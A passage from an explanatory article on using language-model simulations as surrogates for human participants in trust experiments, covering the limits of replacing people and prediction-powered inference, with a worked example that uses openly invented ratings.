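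Ranking ideas by predicted effect makes more sense, because GPT-4's forecasts correlated well with real effects. Small effects are still hard to predict. Hullman and colleagues describe simulations that predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects correctly, and both errors were among the smaller effects. They put typical effects in social science at correlations of about 0.1 to 0.35, and the effect of similarity after a short interaction is in the middle of that range. Researchers should also test some low-ranked ideas on people, since otherwise they won't find out what the simulation misses.

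To estimate an effect, such as how much shared values increase trust, a researcher needs human answers to the same questions from the population of interest, and enough of them to measure and correct the model's errors. Getting the direction right or producing plausible averages isn't enough. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) examines whether simulated data support the same hypothesis tests as human data, which is a stricter standard.

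Replacing participants altogether is the most demanding use, and Hullman and colleagues set two conditions for it. First, the model's training data must not contain the experiments, so researchers need either a model with documented training data or experiments newer than the model. Second, the model's errors must not distort the quantity researchers want to estimate. Suppose a model overrates trust by 0.3 points in matching pairs and underrates it by 0.3 in clashing pairs. With equal numbers of each, average trust is right, but the gap between the groups is 0.6 points too large.

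High accuracy doesn't guarantee the second condition. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but a regression based on its labels was off by about 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A researcher would need the human data that the simulation was supposed to replace to rule out such errors.

A more achievable goal is to measure how well a model predicts people within a defined set of situations. The ten basic values and two topics of the Osaka experiment make 110 combinations. A researcher could pick 20 of these at random, recruit people whose strongest values match those in each combination, and compare their ratings with the agents'. Because the choice is random, the model's accuracy on the 20 is a fair estimate of its accuracy on all 110, even if the model has memorised some of them.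 This only works if the researcher has not used those 20 to improve the prompt.

No existing study of value similarity comes close to justifying replacing a human study with a simulation. The Osaka results are most useful for piloting and generating hypotheses, such as that shared values matter more when two people choose a home than when they discuss hobbies.

### Correcting simulated ratings with human ones

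If researchers have some human data, they can combine it with many simulated answers using prediction-powered inference. For a mean, Hullman and colleagues give the formula:

corrected mean = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ − λ [ (1/n) Σ f(Xᵢ) − (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) ]

The first term is the average answer Y from n people. The second is the model's average prediction f for those same people, and the third is its average prediction for N other people from the same population. The weight λ controls how much the predictions count, and researchers choose it to make the result as precise as possible.

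The term in brackets compares the model's predictions for the sample with its predictions for the wider population. If the model predicts lower trust for the sample, the people in it are probably slightly less trusting than the population, and the formula raises their average a little. If the model rates everyone a point too low, the correction doesn't change, because the error appears in both averages and cancels out.

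The trust ratings below are invented and use a five-point scale. Each group contains 100 people, one from each of 100 separate pairs, and the agents have the value profiles of real people.

| | Matching values | Clashing values | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 3.50 | 3.10 | 0.40 |
| Agents simulating those people | 4.40 | 2.30 | 2.10 |
| Agents simulating 10,000 others | 4.50 | 2.20 | 2.30 |
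| Corrected mean, with λ = 0.5 | 3.55 | 3.05 | 0.50 |

For matching pairs, the corrected mean is 3.50 − 0.5 × (4.40 − 4.50) = 3.55. For clashing pairs, it is 3.10 − 0.5 × (2.30 − 2.20) = 3.05. The corrected gap is 0.5 points, compared with 2.3 points when estimated from the agents alone.

When N is much larger than n, the best λ is roughly the correlation between human and simulated ratings within a group, multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations (human divided by simulated). If the correlation is 0.3 and the standard deviations are 1.0 for the human ratings and 0.6 for the simulated ones, λ is 0.3 × 1.0 / 0.6 = 0.5, as in the example.

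The same correlation determines how much the simulation helps. If it is ρ, the combined data are about as precise as this many human answers:

effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ²)

With a correlation of 0.3, 100 people count as about 110. The margin of error for the gap in the example shrinks only from 0.28 to 0.26 points, despite 20,000 extra simulated ratings. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 people would count as 133, and with 0.9, they would count as 526.

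Adding simulated responses to human data has so far increased the effective sample size only slightly. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. In two large social surveys, the gain was up to 14%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and human responses. Models have so far been poor at predicting how a particular person will react to another, so the gain might be even smaller for studies of trust between two people.

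To have an 80% chance of detecting the similarity effect expected after a short conversation, a researcher needs about 85 matching and 85 clashing pairs, with one rating from each pair. A 14% gain would cut the total by about 20 pairs, to 75 of each kind. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) works out when this and related methods make experiments more precise, and provides software for dividing a budget between people and simulations.

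The method cannot correct the existing Osaka ratings. It requires the simulated people to come from the same population as the human participants, and no population consists of people who each care about almost nothing except one value. A study that used the method would first have to measure people's values, let them talk and record their ratings. The researcher could then give agents the same value profiles and run as many further conversations as the budget allowed.
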